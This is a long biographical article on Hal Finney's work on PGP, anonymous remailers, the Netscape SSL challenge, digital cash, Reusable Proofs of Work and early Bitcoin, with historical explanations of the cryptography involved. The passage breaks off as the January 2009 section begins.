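# Hal Finney's life and work: PGP, cypherpunk cryptography, RPOW and Bitcoin

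## Caltech, video games, PGP and anonymous email, 1974 to 2011

Harold Thomas "Hal" Finney II (May 4, 1956 – August 28, 2014) was an American programmer who worked mainly on cryptography, the techniques for keeping messages secret and proving who wrote them. He wrote much of the second version of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), the email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann first released in 1991, and he ran some of the earliest servers for anonymous email. In 2004 he built an experimental system of digital tokens called RPOW. In January 2009 he received the first transaction in Bitcoin, the digital currency whose inventor used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto. Some people have since argued that Finney was Nakamoto or helped him, but Finney denied it.

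### Caltech and the games

Finney finished high school in Arcadia, a suburb of Los Angeles, in 1974 and went on to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He earned his bachelor's degree in engineering in 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hal Finney dies at 58; software developer and privacy activist* (2014). He said in Intellivision Revolution's *Hal Finney Interview* that he was a few units short of graduating in 1978, so he took a full-time job that summer and finished his classes on the side.

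Finney worked at APh Technological Consulting in Pasadena, a contractor that wrote most of the early software for Mattel's Intellivision game console. He started with cash registers and then moved to sound effects. He tried to make the console's sound chip produce speech, without much success, though one attempt was used for the umpire's "Yer Out!" in a baseball game. His first complete game was Space Battle, and he recalled that the hard part was fitting everything into a 4-kilobyte cartridge. In Star Strike he kept the sound low so that players would turn up their televisions, then played the final explosion at full volume. He also wrote about half a dozen games for the rival Atari 2600, each in a few weeks.

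Atarimania's *Astroblast* entry names Finney as the programmer of that 1982 Atari cartridge. Arcade History's *Astroblast* entry identifies it as the Atari version of Mattel's Astrosmash, which explains why lists of his games often include Astrosmash by mistake. Finney said he wrote only two games for the Intellivision itself. Space Battle and Star Strike account for both, which also suggests that Astrosmash, an Intellivision game, was not his.

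He stayed at APh until about 1986 and never thought of himself as mainly a games programmer. He worked for Green Hills Software from 1990 to 1996, according to CryptoSlate. While there, he began working on PGP as a volunteer in his spare time.

### Keys, signatures and PGP 2.0

In *Why Remailers I*, a November 1992 post, Finney recalled that somebody on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, had mentioned PGP, and that he downloaded it out of a casual interest in codes. Greenberg (2014) wrote in *Nakamoto's Neighbor*, a Forbes profile, that Finney learned of PGP from the cypherpunks, a mailing list whose members promoted privacy by writing and spreading cryptographic software. That list began in 1992, a year after PGP came out, so Finney's version fits the dates better.

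Older ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people have to share a secret before they can write to each other privately. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person has a pair of keys, one published and one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it.

The owner of the same pair of keys can also use the secret key to make a digital signature, a value that anyone can check with the public key. For speed, programs sign a hash of the message instead of the whole message. A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length (160 bits for SHA-1, the function Finney used in later work). Nobody can feasibly work back from the value to the data, or find data that produces a value chosen in advance. Changing one letter of the message changes the hash, so the signature no longer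 matches.

PGP applies these tools to ordinary email. To encrypt a letter to Joe, the program makes a random one-time key, encrypts the letter with it using a fast conventional cipher, then encrypts the key with Joe's public key and sends both. Joe's copy of PGP reverses the steps.

Version 1.0 used a cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself, which proved weak. Version 2.0, released in September 1992, replaced it with a published cipher called IDEA and added a new trust model, a way of deciding which public keys to trust. Finney told Greenberg that, working closely with Zimmermann, he had coded "the bulk of the changes" between the two versions. Zimmermann said the trust model was very complex and crucial to PGP's success, and called Finney's contribution enormous. Both men were speaking more than twenty years later, but they were the two people best placed to know, and Zimmermann credited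 Finney with work he could have claimed himself.

Few people knew of Finney's work on PGP at the time. Strong encryption counted as a weapon under U.S. export rules, and federal investigators were looking into whether PGP's spread abroad had broken the law. Zimmermann told the Los Angeles Times that he kept Finney's contributions quiet to shield him from the investigation, and that as a result Finney didn't get the credit he deserved.

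### The web of trust

Anyone can make a pair of keys and put someone else's name on the public one. The forger can then decrypt any message encrypted with that key. In *Transitive trust and MLM*, Finney (1996) described the problem as knowing that a key really belongs to a particular person, or at least to a particular name and email address. Companies tended to favor a hierarchy, in which an official authority vouches for everyone's key. PGP users instead vouch for one another by signing each other's keys, an arrangement called the web of trust.

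PGP distinguishes between a key's validity and trust in its owner. Validity means that the key belongs to the person named on it, which the program computes. Trust means that this person checks identities carefully before signing other people's keys. Only the user can judge that, so PGP prompts the user for it. A key counts as valid if the user has signed it personally, or if enough trusted people with valid keys have signed it. By default, PGP 2 required one signature from somebody the user trusted fully, or two from people the user trusted in part.

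Suppose Alice wants to write to Joe.

1. Alice has met Bob, checked his key and signed it. Bob's key is valid. She has also told PGP that she trusts Bob fully.
2. Bob has signed Carol's key. PGP therefore treats Carol's key as valid.
3. Carol has signed Joe's key. But Alice knows nothing about Carol and has given her no trust rating, so Carol's signature counts for nothing and Joe's key stays unproven.

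A chain of signatures runs from Alice to Joe, but this alone doesn't make Joe's key valid for her. If Alice learns enough about Carol to trust her fully, Carol's signature makes the key valid. If she trusts Carol only partly, she also needs a signature on Joe's key from someone else she partly trusts.

On March 30, 1994, Finney (1994) wrote *Web of Trust?*, a note now circulated as *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, to correct the many users who believed that the chain alone was enough. He explained that a user can reach the people he knows and the people they know, "and that is it." PGP can follow a longer chain only if the user already knows and trusts everyone along it except the last person. The phrase "web of trust" suggested the well-known finding that any two people are about six acquaintances apart, and so a network in which almost anyone could reach almost anyone securely.

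He expected this to lead people to collect "huge laundry lists of signatures" in the hope that a stranger would recognize a name. He also expected centralized services to start certifying keys, which would bring back the faceless authority that PGP users had wanted to avoid. He proposed a second type of signature that would vouch for a person's care in signing as well as for his identity, perhaps with a numerical rating. The 1998 OpenPGP standard, which Finney co-wrote, provides for both such signatures and ratings.

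In February 1995 another subscriber, W. Kinney, objected that the web of trust alone was not certifying keys reliably across the whole internet. Finney (1995) replied in *Re: the problem that destroyed PGP* by reposting his note from the previous year, which was closer to agreeing with Kinney than to defending the web of trust.

### Anonymous remailers

Encryption hides an email's contents but not who is writing to whom, because the addresses must stay readable for the email to be delivered. A remailer is a server that strips the sender's identity from an email and forwards it.

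The Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney* page credits Finney with building the first anonymous remailer, while other accounts credit Eric Hughes, a founder of the cypherpunks. Posts in the cypherpunks' mailing list archive resolve most of the disagreement. On September 25, 1992, Hughes (1992), in *the hopping remailer is done*, posted a working program that could pass a message through several hops. He warned that it was "not at all secure by itself" and named encryption as the next project. Eighteen days later, Finney (1992), in *New remailer*, reported that he had installed Hughes's software on his work computer and added automatic decryption with PGP. Hughes therefore wrote the cypherpunks' first remailer, and Finney was the first to add PGP decryption to it. In his 2013 memoir, *Bitcoin and Me*, Finney claimed less than his admirers do, writing that he "ran the first cryptographically based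 anonymous remailer", and the record supports that wording.

The addition mattered because a message that hops between servers without encryption carries its whole route in plain view. Finney (1993), in *How to use the Cypherpunks Remailers*, showed how to hide the route by nesting. Sue wants to write to Joe through two servers:

1. She writes the letter, puts an instruction above it to forward it to Joe, and encrypts the whole with the public key of the server that will handle it last.
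2. Above the resulting block she puts an instruction to forward it to that last server. She encrypts everything again, this time with the public key of the server that will handle it first, and sends it there.
3. The server that receives her mail decrypts the outer layer. Inside is an unreadable block and the address of the other server. It removes Sue's name and passes the block on.
4. The last server decrypts the inner layer, finds Joe's address and delivers the letter.

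The entry server's operator knows that Sue sent something but not to whom, and the exit server's operator knows that Joe received something but not from whom. Finney compared this scheme to sealing one envelope inside another. If Sue first encrypts the letter itself with Joe's public key, neither operator can read it.

The same trick allowed replies. Sue could encrypt her own address with a remailer's public key and give Joe the result. Joe would paste that block at the top of his answer and send it to the remailer. Only the remailer could decrypt the address, and it would then forward the mail to Sue. Two people could correspond this way without either knowing who the other was.

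None of this was robust in 1992. Finney told the list that anyone with administrator access to his work computer could read the pass phrase protecting the remailer's secret key. The machine's only link to the outside world was a 2400-baud modem. Because there were only two servers, their operators could defeat the scheme by sharing information. Somebody watching the traffic at both ends could try to match messages by their timing and size. In February 1993, Finney wrote in *Why Remailers II* that real protection would take hundreds or thousands of remailers, with each message mixed with tens of thousands of others and encrypted afresh at each step. It would also take dummy messages to disguise when people were writing.

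### The political case

Finney wrote *Why Remailers I* after Tim May, another founder of the cypherpunks, remarked that few people on the list had shown any interest in the remailers. Credit agencies, large companies and governments, Finney argued, were building ever larger databases about individuals, who had little say in the matter. David Chaum, a cryptographer whose designs for anonymous messages and digital cash Finney had found in a library search, had shown that people could deal with organizations and prove what they needed to without revealing their identities, while both sides remained protected against fraud. Finney expected no large organization to adopt such a system, because it would lose power by doing so, and concluded that individuals would have to build it themselves. Anonymous mail was the foundation, because no transaction can be private if every message reveals its sender.

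Paul Ferguson, another reader of the list, understood the need for private communication but not for anonymity. If you feel strongly about something, he asked, why wouldn't you want the recipient to know who you are? Finney answered directly that two people who know each other may still want to hide from third parties that they are in touch. He also made a more ambitious argument, that pseudonyms let people argue for unpopular views and earn a reputation by the quality of their ideas instead of their job, age or wealth. He thought signed names did little to prevent nuisance messages ("People can stand behind all kinds of idiotic ideas") and that the solution was to filter mail by the writer's reputation, pseudonymous or not. His more ambitious argument depended on such filtering software, which nobody had yet written.

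In January 1994 Finney published *Politics vs Technology*, which rejected what he called "cypherpunks dogma". Mike Ingle, who had written a disk encryption program, had told the list that technological gains are permanent, that politics is useful only for buying time, and that people who want to change the world should write code instead of protesting. Finney's main counterexample was Clipper, the government's 1993 encryption plan. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that a device using the scheme would send a copy of each conversation's key along with the conversation, encrypted with a key the government knew, so that the government could get in. Finney wrote that if Clipper failed, it would be because of political maneuvering. He also argued that Zimmermann faced a possible ten years in prison, and that nobody can escape from jail into cyberspace. Even legal software was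 hard to keep available, because sites that carried PGP in the United States had been closing one after another.

Finney concluded that "we will have the kind of society that most people want", so anyone who wants privacy has to persuade others that it is worth having. He likened withdrawing into technology to pulling the blankets over one's head.

Finney was hard to dismiss as a bystander, because he had spent two years writing the kind of code Ingle was praising, some of it for the program under investigation. Later events partly supported his view. The investigation of Zimmermann closed in 1996, and Clipper collapsed under public opposition. But Clipper also had a technical flaw, which Matt Blaze found some months after Finney's post, that let users defeat the part of the chip that gave the government access.

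### The Netscape challenge

Export law also limited the encryption in web browsers. Netscape, which made the leading browser, protected online orders with a protocol called SSL (Secure Sockets Layer). The version it could sell abroad kept only 40 bits of each key secret, which left 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Cryptographers knew a determined amateur could try them all, but nobody had done so in public.

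In July 1995 Finney placed an order with Netscape's own server under a false name, recorded the encrypted traffic and posted it. The task was to "recover the name and address info I entered in the form", as quoted in the news report *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995).

Damien Doligez, a young researcher at the French institute INRIA, announced the answer in mid-August. That Whispering Wolf (1995) forwarded his announcement to a security mailing list in *SSL message broken*. Doligez had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, where most of the staff were on vacation. The machines tested an average of 850,000 keys a second and found the right one after eight days, having covered a little more than half of the possibilities. The decrypted order was from a Mr. Cosmic Kumquat of SSL Trusters Inc., 1234 Squeamish Ossifrage Road.

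Adam Back in Britain, Eric Young in Australia and David Byers in Sweden had found the key about two hours before Doligez, during what they regarded as a test of their software. Young began at the middle of the range and worked upward, but the key lay about one percent below the middle, as Finney (1995) noted in *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* when he confirmed the result. Byers found it while searching the half that Young had left out. By the figures in Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, the team had tried more than 99.6% of all the keys by then. Byers used a single parallel computer, a MasPar, which could have searched the entire range alone in about nine days, according to Andy (1995) in the same thread.

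Finney posted another challenge that August. This time about 200 people shared the work over the internet, and Clayton says it took 31.8 hours.

Finney's challenge exposed a weakness in the export rule rather than in SSL itself. Each additional secret bit doubles the work of the attack, so it was infeasible against the version for American customers, which kept all 128 bits secret. Doligez observed that the exportable version was meant to be weak enough for governments to break and strong enough to stop amateurs, but that it did not stop amateurs. Finney hoped the result would help Microsoft and other companies in their lobbying for permission to export 56-bit encryption.

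### From PGP Inc. to retirement

After the investigation closed, Zimmermann founded PGP Inc. in 1996 and hired Finney as one of its first employees. PGP Inc. was a different firm from PGP Corporation, although biographies often use the second name for both, as Finney did himself in *Bitcoin and Me*. Network Associates, the security company later called McAfee, bought PGP Inc. after about two years. PGP Corporation started in 2002 and bought the PGP products from Network Associates. According to CryptoSlate, Finney moved there in 2004. Symantec acquired PGP Corporation in 2010, so Finney ended his career working for the software's fourth owner.

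He also helped turn PGP from a product into a public standard called OpenPGP. It specifies the format of keys, signatures and messages so that programs from different makers can read each other's mail. The *Hal Finney* page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, lists him as an author of both the 1998 version and the 2007 revision.

Between the two, in August 2006, Finney posted the details of an attack to the OpenPGP mailing list. The cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher had presented it in a short talk at that month's CRYPTO conference. The attack let a forger without the secret key produce signatures that some software accepted as genuine, and other people had to act on it quickly.

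RSA, the signature method in question, has a public key made up of a large number n and a small exponent, often 3. With an exponent of 3, a program checks a signature s by computing the remainder of s³ after division by n. The result should be a block with a fixed form: a short header, a long run of filler bytes, a marker that names the hash function, and the hash of the message at the end. Some programs read the block from the left and stopped at the hash, without checking whether anything followed it. A forger could therefore shorten the filler, move the hash to the left and let the remaining bytes take any value. He could then use ordinary arithmetic to find a number whose cube began with the right bytes. Because the cube is smaller than n, taking the remainder leaves it unchanged, and the forger doesn't need the secret key.

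Finney worked the example of a 3,072-bit key. Let D be the 288 bits that hold the marker and the SHA-1 hash, and let N = 2²⁸⁸ − D. If N is divisible by 3 (and the forger can keep making small changes to his message until it is), the forged signature is

s = 2¹⁰¹⁹ − 2³⁴N/3

and its cube is

s³ = 2³⁰⁵⁷ − 2²⁰⁷²N + a much smaller remainder.

In binary, the two large terms give exactly the header, the filler, the marker and the hash. The remainder falls in the part of the block that the faulty programs ignored. The attack did not break the mathematics of RSA, and programs could prevent it by checking the whole block. OpenSSL and Mozilla, whose code handled much of the web's encryption, both released fixes that September.

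Finney developed the motor neuron disease ALS in 2009 and kept working while his symptoms were mild. Fatigue and trouble with his voice forced him to retire in early 2011, after about twenty years on PGP.

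## Digital cash and Reusable Proofs of Work, 1993 to 2004

Finney had argued that people who want to deal with each other privately first need anonymous mail. They also need a private way to pay. In 1993 he wrote several pieces on how digital cash could provide one, and in 2004 he built his own token system, Reusable Proofs of Work.

### Records and copies

In *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash* (1993), an essay for the Extropians' magazine *Extropy*, Finney listed the records people already left in everyday life. Every credit card purchase went into a database, phone companies used their call logs for marketing, and banks photocopied checks. New "matching" techniques combined several databases to reveal more than any one of them did. That August, in *Digital Cash & Privacy*, he wrote that each order he placed with his Visa card left a record of how much he had spent and where. He could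 mail cash instead, but that was insecure and inconvenient.

A shopkeeper can take a banknote without asking who the customer is because banknotes are hard to copy, but a digital token is a string of bits that can be copied exactly. In *Digital cash issues*, a post to the cypherpunks in May 1993, Finney called double-spending, in which someone sends the same piece of cash to more than one seller, "the big issue". A bank can prevent this by numbering its tokens and looking up each number at the time of sale. But then the bank knows who withdrew and who deposited each token, which is the record that digital cash was meant to avoid.

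David Chaum's solution was the blind signature, which lets a bank sign a token without seeing it. In the RSA version, which uses the signature method described above, the bank has a public key (n, e) and a secret exponent d. All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by n.

1. Alice picks a random token number m and a second random number r. She sends the bank m·rᵉ, which looks like noise.
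2. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs what she sent. Since d undoes e, the result is (m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r.
3. Alice divides by r. She now has mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

When a seller deposits the token, the bank can verify its signature and check whether m has been deposited before. It can't tell which customer withdrew the token, because it didn't see m at the time of withdrawal.

This still requires the seller to contact the bank during every sale. Chaum was also working on "off-line" cash, which a seller could accept without contacting the bank, though Finney thought it would have problems on a network. Finney explained one such scheme, by Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor, in *Detecting Double Spending* (October 1993). Alice opens her account under her real name, but her spending stays anonymous unless she spends the same token twice, which lets the bank identify her.

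The scheme hides Alice's account number inside the token, split into pairs of numbers. One half of each pair is random. The other half is the account number with its bits flipped wherever the random half has a 1. If the account number is 1011 and the random half is 0110, the other half is 1101. Neither half alone reveals the account number, but anyone with both can recover it. When Alice pays, the seller picks at random which half of each pair she must reveal. The bank receives these halves and learns nothing from them. If she spends the token again, the second seller chooses at random again. With twenty pairs, the chance that both sellers choose identically is about one in a million. Otherwise the bank gets both halves of at least one pair and can recover her account number. To stop Alice from building in a false number, the bank has her prepare extra candidates and open a random selection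 before it signs the rest.

The penalty comes only after Alice has the goods, so it works only if the bank can find her and make her pay. Finney's own system would check every token online.

### Hashcash and bit gold

Chaum's cash depended on a bank, and his company, DigiCash, filed for bankruptcy before the end of the 1990s. In 1997 Adam Back, who had helped break Finney's Netscape challenge, came up with hashcash, a token that no bank had to issue. Hashcash is a proof of work, a value that takes a lot of computation to find and almost none to check. Back meant it as a kind of postage. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly bother an ordinary sender, but would make it impractical to send millions.

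A piece of hashcash is a line of text whose SHA-1 hash begins with a certain number of zero bits. Nobody can control the hash, so the only way to find such a line is to try one variation after another. The average number of tries doubles with each extra zero bit and is about a million for 20 bits and about a billion for 30. The recipient checks the result by hashing the line once. Finney's explanation, which survives in the Nakamoto Institute's *RPOW Theory*, includes a token whose hash starts 0000000a86d4. Each of the seven leading hexadecimal zeros stands for four zero bits, so this is a 28-bit token.

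A hashcash token can be used only once. Finney estimated that a 36-bit token would take his laptop about a day to generate. If he could attach it to a million messages, the work per message would be negligible. The text of a token therefore includes its purpose, such as the recipient's email address, so that nobody else will accept it. Recipients also keep a list of the tokens they have received recently and reject repeats. The text includes a date so that they can discard old entries.

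That means hashcash can work as postage but not as money, since the recipient can't pass it on. The researcher Nick Szabo had proposed "bit gold", digital tokens that would be valuable because they were provably costly to make, as gold is. Finney wanted to build a simple working version of it. In *RPOW - What Is This?*, he credited a 1999 paper by Markus Jakobsson and Ari Juels on reusing proofs of work with anticipating many of his concepts.

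### How RPOW worked

Finney announced Reusable Proofs of Work on August 15, 2004, and invited people to try "my new hashcash-based server", as he called it in *RPOW - Reusable Proofs of Work*. An exchange went as follows:

1. The user's program sends the server a piece of hashcash made for that server, or an RPOW token received from somebody else. With it goes a new random number for the server to sign.
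2. The server checks that the hashcash has enough zero bits, or that the old token carries a valid signature.
3. It looks for the incoming token on its list of tokens already used. If the token is there, the server refuses. If not, the server adds it to the list.
4. The server signs the new number and returns it as a new token of equal value.

When Alice pays Bob with a token, Bob's program immediately exchanges it for a fresh one. If the exchange succeeds, any copy that Alice kept is worthless, and Bob can use the fresh token to pay Carol. Each token works only once, but its replacement represents the same original day of computing.

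The RPOW server's signature proves that a token is genuine, so the server needs a list only of tokens already used, not of those in circulation. Tokens have no registered owner, and whoever presents one first can use it. Many summaries describe the system differently. The Nakamoto Institute's *RPOW* summary states that the server registers each token to a user's key and that users sign orders to transfer it. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Genesis Files* describes a database of issued tokens that the server marks as spent. Finney's own theory page describes neither arrangement.

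An RPOW token has four main fields. The *value* is the number of bits of work the token represents, from 20 to 50. The *id* contains 20 random bytes and other data, including which server will accept the token. The *keyid* identifies the signing key, and the *bignum* is the signature. The user's program uses repeated hashing to expand the id into a 1,024-bit number m and sends m to the server, which signs it with its secret exponent.

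Finney gave each value its own public exponent. A 20-bit token uses 65537, and each higher value uses the next prime number: 65539 for 21 bits, 65543 for 22, and so on up to 65809 for 50. A token of value v with signature s is valid if

s^(e_v) mod n = m,

where e_v is the exponent for v. If somebody changes the value field from 20 to 30, the program checking the token uses the exponent for 30 and the check fails. One modulus n thus serves for 31 denominations.

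Signing a 50-bit token takes the server no longer than signing a 20-bit one, so only the exchange rule keeps high values scarce. Users could split and combine tokens, provided that the sum of 2 to the power of the value was the same on both sides. Finney gave the example of two 24s, a 25 and two 29s exchanged for a 26 and a 30:

2²⁴ + 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ + 2²⁹ + 2²⁹ = 2²⁵ + 2²⁵ + 2³⁰ = 2²⁶ + 2³⁰

Both sides come to 1,140,850,688, the average number of hashes that the tokens represent.

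Combining tokens also made the work more predictable. Finding a single 36-bit token might take an hour or three days. Finney suggested making 64 tokens of 30 bits, at roughly half an hour each, and merging them. The average total time was the same, but quick and slow searches mostly offset each other, so the typical deviation fell from about a day to about three hours. An exchange could accept at most eight tokens and return at most eight, so the merging took nine exchanges.

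### A server that did not trust its owner

Whoever held the server's secret key could sign any number of 50-bit tokens without doing any work. Finney wanted to make forgery impossible even for himself, so he ran the server program on an IBM 4758, a small computer on a plug-in card that erases its secrets when it detects tampering. Banks used the card for their own keys. Sean Smith, one of its main designers, had students at Dartmouth College working on similar projects, which convinced Finney that the approach could work.

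The card could sign a statement identifying the program it was running, a feature known as remote attestation. IBM's root key signed a key for each model of card, and the model's key signed a device key that the card generated for itself. The secret half of the device key never left the card. The chain of signatures continued through the card's startup software and operating system to the application, here the RPOW server. The final statement included the SHA-1 hash of the running program and the public keys the program had generated.

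Finney published the source code. To verify the server, a user compiled the code with the same tools Finney had used, including an old version of the GCC compiler, and hashed the result. If the hash matched the one the card had signed, the server was running the published code, which the user could check for back doors. The client software automatically compared the card's hash with an approved one, but only someone who had rebuilt the program knew for certain that the approved hash belonged to the published code. Finney's build instructions survive in the Nakamoto Institute's *Building the Server*.

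On the cryptography mailing list the next day, Taral (2004), in *RPOW*, asked what would stop Finney from "simply faking" the attestation. Finney (2004), in *RPOW*, replied that the attestation chain began with a root key that IBM had published in a manual. He also could not copy a real card's attestation and run a dishonest server beside it, because users encrypted their messages with a key named in the attestation, and only the program on the card could decrypt them. Wheeler (2004), in *RPOW*, brought up known exploits against 4758 cards. Finney answered that the researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton had exploited a flaw in IBM's own application for the card, which RPOW did not use, but added that his program might well have errors too.

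Finney described another possible attack by the card's owner in the Nakamoto Institute's *IBM 4758 Security Model*. To help with debugging, the card let an owner load a new program while keeping the old program's stored data. Finney could have loaded a program that printed the signing keys. Because the ownership keys in IBM's free development tools were public, so could anyone else with access to the card. The RPOW program therefore encrypted its secrets with a key that the card deleted whenever its software changed, after which nobody could decrypt them.

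Users still had to trust IBM. In the Nakamoto Institute's *IBM Security*, Finney wrote that IBM could certify a key that was not in a card at all or build a deliberately weak card, or an employee could steal the root key. He thought the risk was small because banks relied on the same cards for far larger sums, and RPOW was "small fry" by comparison. A week after the launch, the programming blog ImperialViolet (2004) made a similar argument and noted that users were trusting IBM only to build the devices honestly, not to run the token system. According to the Nakamoto Institute's *RPOW Crypto Peculiarities*, two digits of the root key were transposed on IBM's web page, and users had to find the correct version in the manual.

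At the time, the computer industry was promoting similar hardware for home computers under the name "Trusted Computing", and critics feared that companies would use it to control what people did with their own machines. Finney instead used the technology to let users check up on the server. James Donald called this "trusted computing in reverse" in *An interesting technology for cashlike tokens* (2004). In *Reusable Proofs of Work*, the project's home page, Finney called the general idea "Transparent Servers" and presented RPOW as the first of a planned series.

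### Could the server trace a token?

Patents covered blind signatures in much of the world, so Finney left them out of RPOW. The server program therefore received the same number when it signed a token and when someone handed that token in. A program written to record these numbers could have linked the two exchanges.

Finney's program kept no such list, as he explained in the Nakamoto Institute's *RPOW Privacy*. The card had too little room for the list of used tokens, so the ordinary computer that housed the card, which he called the host, stored it. But the program scrambled each entry with a secret prefix, so the host received only random characters. The card kept a fingerprint of the whole list to detect any changes by the host. The link between user and card was also encrypted. The host had access to users' internet addresses, the times of their exchanges and the sizes of their messages,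 but not to the identities of the tokens they exchanged.

The system leaked one kind of information to the host, because the same token always had to produce the same scrambled entry for the server to catch repeats. If Alice used a token and then also gave it to Bob, the host could see that Bob was submitting a used token and when someone had first used it.

Finney wrote that this gave "much the same protection" as blinding, but that was true only as long as the attestation could be trusted. A blind signature prevents even a dishonest bank from tracing a token, whereas RPOW's users depended on the card and the code for privacy as well as for protection against forgery. Back described the system on the mailing list as "very like Chaum's online ecash protocol" without the blinding. Finney planned to offer blinding as an option in the client once the patent began to expire in 2005. In February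 2005 he added support for Tor, a network of volunteer servers that hides a user's internet address.

### What was it for?

The sharpest criticism on the mailing list came from a subscriber named Bear, who argued that almost every use for a proof of work depends on the sender doing the work at that moment. Once people can store and trade proofs, he argued, somebody can stockpile them or sell them as a business, and a proof no longer slows anybody down. He thought digital cash already covered the remaining uses.

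Finney replied that he knew of no working digital cash. He thought of RPOW tokens as "a sort of 'play money'", and he planned to use them as betting chips in online card and dice games he had written. He thought they had the rarity of bit gold without gold's appeal, so perhaps "bit copper" was a better name. He accepted that a market in tokens might develop and saw no harm in it, since the tokens could then serve as electronic cash. He wrote that the main question was whether any use would be compelling enough for people to buy the tokens.

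Finney's reply did not refute Bear's point about traffic control, that a user with a thousand stored tokens can send a thousand requests at once. Reuse suited email better, because most people receive about as much mail as they send and could pay for outgoing messages with tokens from incoming ones. The price per message could then be far higher than with ordinary hashcash. Spammers receive almost no mail and would have to compute or buy every token. Matt Crawford asked how one mail server could assure the next that a sender had paid for a message. Finney answered that the first server would exchange the token for a new one and pass that along.

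ImperialViolet was not yet convinced that RPOW was "actually very useful", but considered that beside the point. RPOW's achievement was that strangers could check whether its server was honest, and the same method could work for a notary or a financial service.

### Limits and end

The security model made the server hard to maintain. Any change to its code changed its hash, and every client would then reject it. Loading new code would also erase the signing keys, and Finney warned early users that a reload would invalidate their tokens and that they shouldn't go "too crazy hoarding". He therefore had to build in everything he might need later, including a way to replace the signing keys and a way for several servers to accept each other's tokens.

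Each token could be exchanged at only one server, because otherwise people could spend it once at each. If that server failed without warning, its tokens could no longer be exchanged. Finney noted in the Nakamoto Institute's *World of RPOW* that heat or a power fluctuation could cause such a failure by accidentally setting off the card's tamper sensors. He advised users to spread their tokens over several servers, but only his own was running at the time.

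Tokens would also lose value as computers improved. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a token that takes a day to make will take 45 minutes ten years later, and old tokens will be worth no more than new ones. Finney accepted this, and Bitcoin Magazine quotes him as writing that RPOW "is not money and is not intended to be a stable store of value". Bitcoin, which has no central server to fail, later dealt with the problem by making its proof of work harder as computing power grows.

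Few records of RPOW in use survive. Finney presented it at the CodeCon conference in early 2005 and released two new versions that February, according to the Nakamoto Institute's *RPOW News* (2005). He also modified the file-sharing program BitTorrent so that people who kept uploading after their downloads finished could earn tokens and spend them on faster downloads later. In the Nakamoto Institute's *Software Experiments*, he called this a simple experiment that he didn't intend to deploy widely, and he hoped to adapt a spam filter next. By early 2005 IBM had withdrawn the free toolkit that people needed to rebuild the server program, so anyone who wanted to verify Finney's server had to ask him where to find the tools.

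The Human Rights Foundation's *About Hal* says RPOW "never really took off", and Finney eventually posted an undated notice that the project had ended. Bitcoin Magazine suggests that people had no reason to hold tokens that were losing value, and therefore no reason to accept them. This is plausible, but the license for IBM's free tools also limited RPOW to personal, experimental and non-commercial use, so a business could not have adopted Finney's server even if it had wanted the tokens.

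## Bitcoin and the question of whether Finney invented it, 2008 to 2026

RPOW relied on a single server to catch anyone who spent a token twice. On October 31, 2008, Satoshi Nakamoto announced Bitcoin, which needs no such server, in an email to the cryptography mailing list titled *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*. Each computer on the network, called a node, keeps a copy of a public ledger of every payment. Nodes gather new payments into blocks and compete to find a proof of work for the next block. Each block includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who wants to alter an old payment has to redo the work for that block and all later ones, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. If two versions of the chain exist, nodes follow the longer one.

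The node that completes a block receives new coins, 50 at first. The software makes the proof of work harder when blocks arrive faster than about one every ten minutes, so faster computers don't produce more coins. The reward halves every four years. The first four years yield 10.5 million coins, the next four 5.25 million, and so on toward a limit of 21 million.

### Finney's questions

On November 7, Finney replied in *Re: Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* that Bitcoin seemed "a very promising idea". He liked basing security on the assumption that honest participants would have more computing power than an attacker, and compared the approach to Wikipedia, which he had never expected to work. He also saw value in a token that nobody could forge and whose production rate nobody could manipulate. He thought Bitcoin might be a way to build Nick Szabo's bit gold.

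Other readers were less welcoming. Jameson Lopp's *Hal Finney Was Not Satoshi Nakamoto* lists their first three objections: the system wouldn't scale, criminals with networks of hijacked computers would take it over, and nobody would have a reason to want the coins.

Finney objected that he couldn't work out the rules. He didn't know what would happen to a payment if the node that made the next block hadn't received it, or how much of a coin's history the recipient had to check. He was also unsure whether a node following two competing chains would check if a coin spent in one had already been spent in the other. And he didn't see how an attacker with most of the computing power could erase an old payment, since honest nodes would presumably notice. They would, but the attacker can build a longer chain that never included the payment, and the rules require nodes to switch to it. Finney asked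 Satoshi for a formal written description.

Six days later Finney tried to answer some of these questions in a reply to James Donald, who doubted that the nodes could ever agree on who owned what. Finney proposed that each node keep a separate list of waiting payments for every competing chain. If only a fraction f of the nodes heard about a payment, he expected it to take about 1/f blocks to enter the ledger, so a payment known to a quarter of the nodes would wait about four blocks. He was less worried than Donald about why people would run nodes, and thought volunteers might do it out of altruism if Bitcoin proved useful.

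Satoshi replied that a node needs only one list, for the best chain. In January he quoted another part of Finney's message to Adam Back as a good overview. That passage described Bitcoin as "two independent ideas": a shared database that nobody controls and a currency built on top of it.

By then Finney was helping in private. According to Kaplikov, a university lecturer who obtained some of Finney's emails, Satoshi had sent an early version of the code in mid-November to Finney, Donald and another subscriber, Ray Dillinger. Dillinger later recalled that Finney reviewed the scripting language that sets the conditions for spending a coin. Finney also asked Satoshi whether he expected the network to grow to tens, thousands or millions of nodes. In December Satoshi added Finney to the project's page on SourceForge, a site for sharing software.

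### January 2009

Accounts of Bitcoin's first days often differ by a day because Finney lived in California, eight hours behind the UTC time that the ledger uses. Alex Waltz converted the timestamps of the surviving emails, posts and blocks to both time zones in *Who Was the 1st Bitcoin Miner?* The times below are in California time.

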